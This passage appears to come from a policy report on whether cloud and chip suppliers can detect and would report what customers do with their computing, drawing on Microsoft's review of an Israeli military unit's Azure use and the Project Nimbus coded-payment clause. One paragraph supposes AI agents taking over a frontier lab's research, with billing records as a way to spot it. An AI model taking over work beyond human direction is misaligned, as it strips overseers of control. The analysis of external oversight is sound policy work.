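Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit is a better test of what a cloud company can learn from its own records. Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's Defense Ministry had broken its terms of service. The company had reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm to help.

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid that use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

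By 25 September, the review had found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and had not opened any of the customer's files.

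Microsoft informed the ministry, its own employees and the public. In its statements, Microsoft did not mention a report to any other government. It risked losing a government customer, but it was under pressure from employees and shareholders who objected to the work. It limited the commercial damage by disabling only certain subscriptions and services and continuing to provide others, including cybersecurity.

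The ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft also promised to improve its checks before signing contracts related to national security, and gave employees a new channel where they can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. An engineer who noticed that a lab had moved its chips to research might find such a channel useful, although the concerns would go to Microsoft's managers rather than a government.

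The digital rights group Access Now contrasted the September announcement with the one in May and asked whether and when Microsoft had known what the unit was doing. Microsoft has not published enough to settle that. The announcements may differ because the first review had no specific allegation to test. Smith credited The Guardian with having outside sources whose information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. A large storage bill in the Netherlands could have many innocent explanations, and it became much more informative once somebody had described what was stored.

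A cloud company's records of a lab's computing would probably work in the same way. On their own, they might show only that the chips were busy and that less traffic was reaching customers. But if a lab employee said that AI agents had taken over its research in January, the company could check whether the change in its records began that month, without reading the lab's code.

### The coded payments in Project Nimbus

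Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to warn Israel secretly if they hand its data to a foreign court or investigator. In 2021, they signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI services to Israel's government for an initial seven years. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, republished by The Wire, found in leaked documents that the contract requires these warnings.

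The clause deals with gag orders. A court that demands a customer's data can forbid the cloud company to tell the customer, which in this case is Israel. Under the reported contract, the company would alert Israel by sending it a small payment based on the dialling code of the country receiving the data. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). The company would have to pay within 24 hours of handing over the data. If it decided that the gag order forbade even naming the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

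A payment of 1,000 shekels is worth about $300, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice it in the accounts of a $1.2 billion contract. Some legal experts told The Guardian that the arrangement might comply with the letter of the law, while others, including former US prosecutors, thought it could violate a duty of secrecy. The leaked documents suggest that Israeli officials knew their demands "might collide" with US law and that the companies might have to break one obligation or the other.

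Google said any suggestion that it was involved in illegal activity was false. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders. Both companies also denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority (2025), and Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever sent a coded payment. The documents are therefore evidence that the companies promised to give secret warnings, but not that they ever gave one.

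The companies' willingness to accept Israel's conditions reportedly helped them win the contract over Microsoft. The contract also forbids them to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, and imposes heavy financial penalties if they do. According to The Wire, intelligence sources said that after Microsoft cut off access, Israel planned to move its surveillance data to the cloud of Amazon, one of the companies bound by the contract.

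Little seems to have changed since the leak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that both companies had refused to act on its concerns about Nimbus, and that Amazon had ignored its letters.

Project Nimbus is worth about $171 million a year, divided between two companies. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon alone average $11.0 billion a year, about 64 times as much. If the reported clause is genuine, both companies accepted legal risk for a customer that spends far less than a frontier lab. A lab could ask for less, such as prompt notice of every government question that the supplier may lawfully disclose. Most of the powers an official could use without suspecting a crime allow the supplier to tell its customer, so the lab would seldom need a coded signal.

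An Amazon spokesperson also said of Nimbus that the company does not "have visibility into" its customers' workloads. That may be true of code and data but not of billing records, which Microsoft's review shows can help establish what a customer is doing. An official who hears that a cloud company can't see its customers' work should ask what its billing and storage records contain.

### How much five cases can show

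All five cases became public because somebody outside the supplier investigated it or its customer.

| Case | Who brought it to light | Customer | Rule in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei | A research firm that took apart a processor | A Chinese chip designer | US export controls |
| Nvidia and mining | The SEC | Cryptocurrency miners | Duty to inform investors |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Commerce Department investigators, then journalists | A Singapore company | US export controls |
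| Microsoft's review | Journalists and their sources | Israel's Defense Ministry | Microsoft's terms of service |
| Project Nimbus | Journalists with leaked documents | The Israeli government | Secrecy of court orders |

The public record would show suppliers speaking only after somebody exposed them even if some had also reported in secret, because confidential reports that stay confidential leave no public trace. Successful concealment leaves none either. Suppose suppliers noticed 50 worrying changes in their customers' behaviour, reported 20 of them in secret and kept quiet about the other 30. If journalists uncovered a tenth of the silences, the public would know of three suppliers that had kept quiet and none that had reported. If the suppliers had kept quiet about all 50, the public would know of five. Nobody could tell from such small numbers whether suppliers had reported 40% of what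 they saw or nothing.

The customers also differ from a frontier lab. Four of the five cases involve foreign customers, and two involve possible breaches of export controls, where a supplier that stays silent may be breaking the law. A cloud company would have weaker grounds for reporting an American lab's lawful research than TSMC had for reporting Sophgo, and would also face the ban on volunteering customer records. These differences suggest that suppliers would be less willing to report a lab than the five cases alone imply.

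Rivalry could make suppliers more willing to report a customer. TSMC does not design chips that compete with its customers' products, and Nvidia was not trying to overtake the cryptocurrency miners. The five cases therefore provide very little evidence about whether a supplier with its own AI models, such as Google or SpaceX, would report a customer to slow it down.

These cases are better evidence about what suppliers can know. The Microsoft review and the SEC's findings against Nvidia both concern facts that a company could establish without opening a customer's files, and neither depends on how many other suppliers stayed silent. Suppliers' counts can still be wrong. In the Megaspeed case, Bloomberg found the error in Nvidia's count only by comparing it with other evidence.

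A government could assess companies' willingness to report much better than journalists can. The Commerce Department's inspector general could count how often chip and cloud companies have volunteered information about a customer, and how often an outside discovery prompted them to. Publishing the totals would not identify any supplier or lab.
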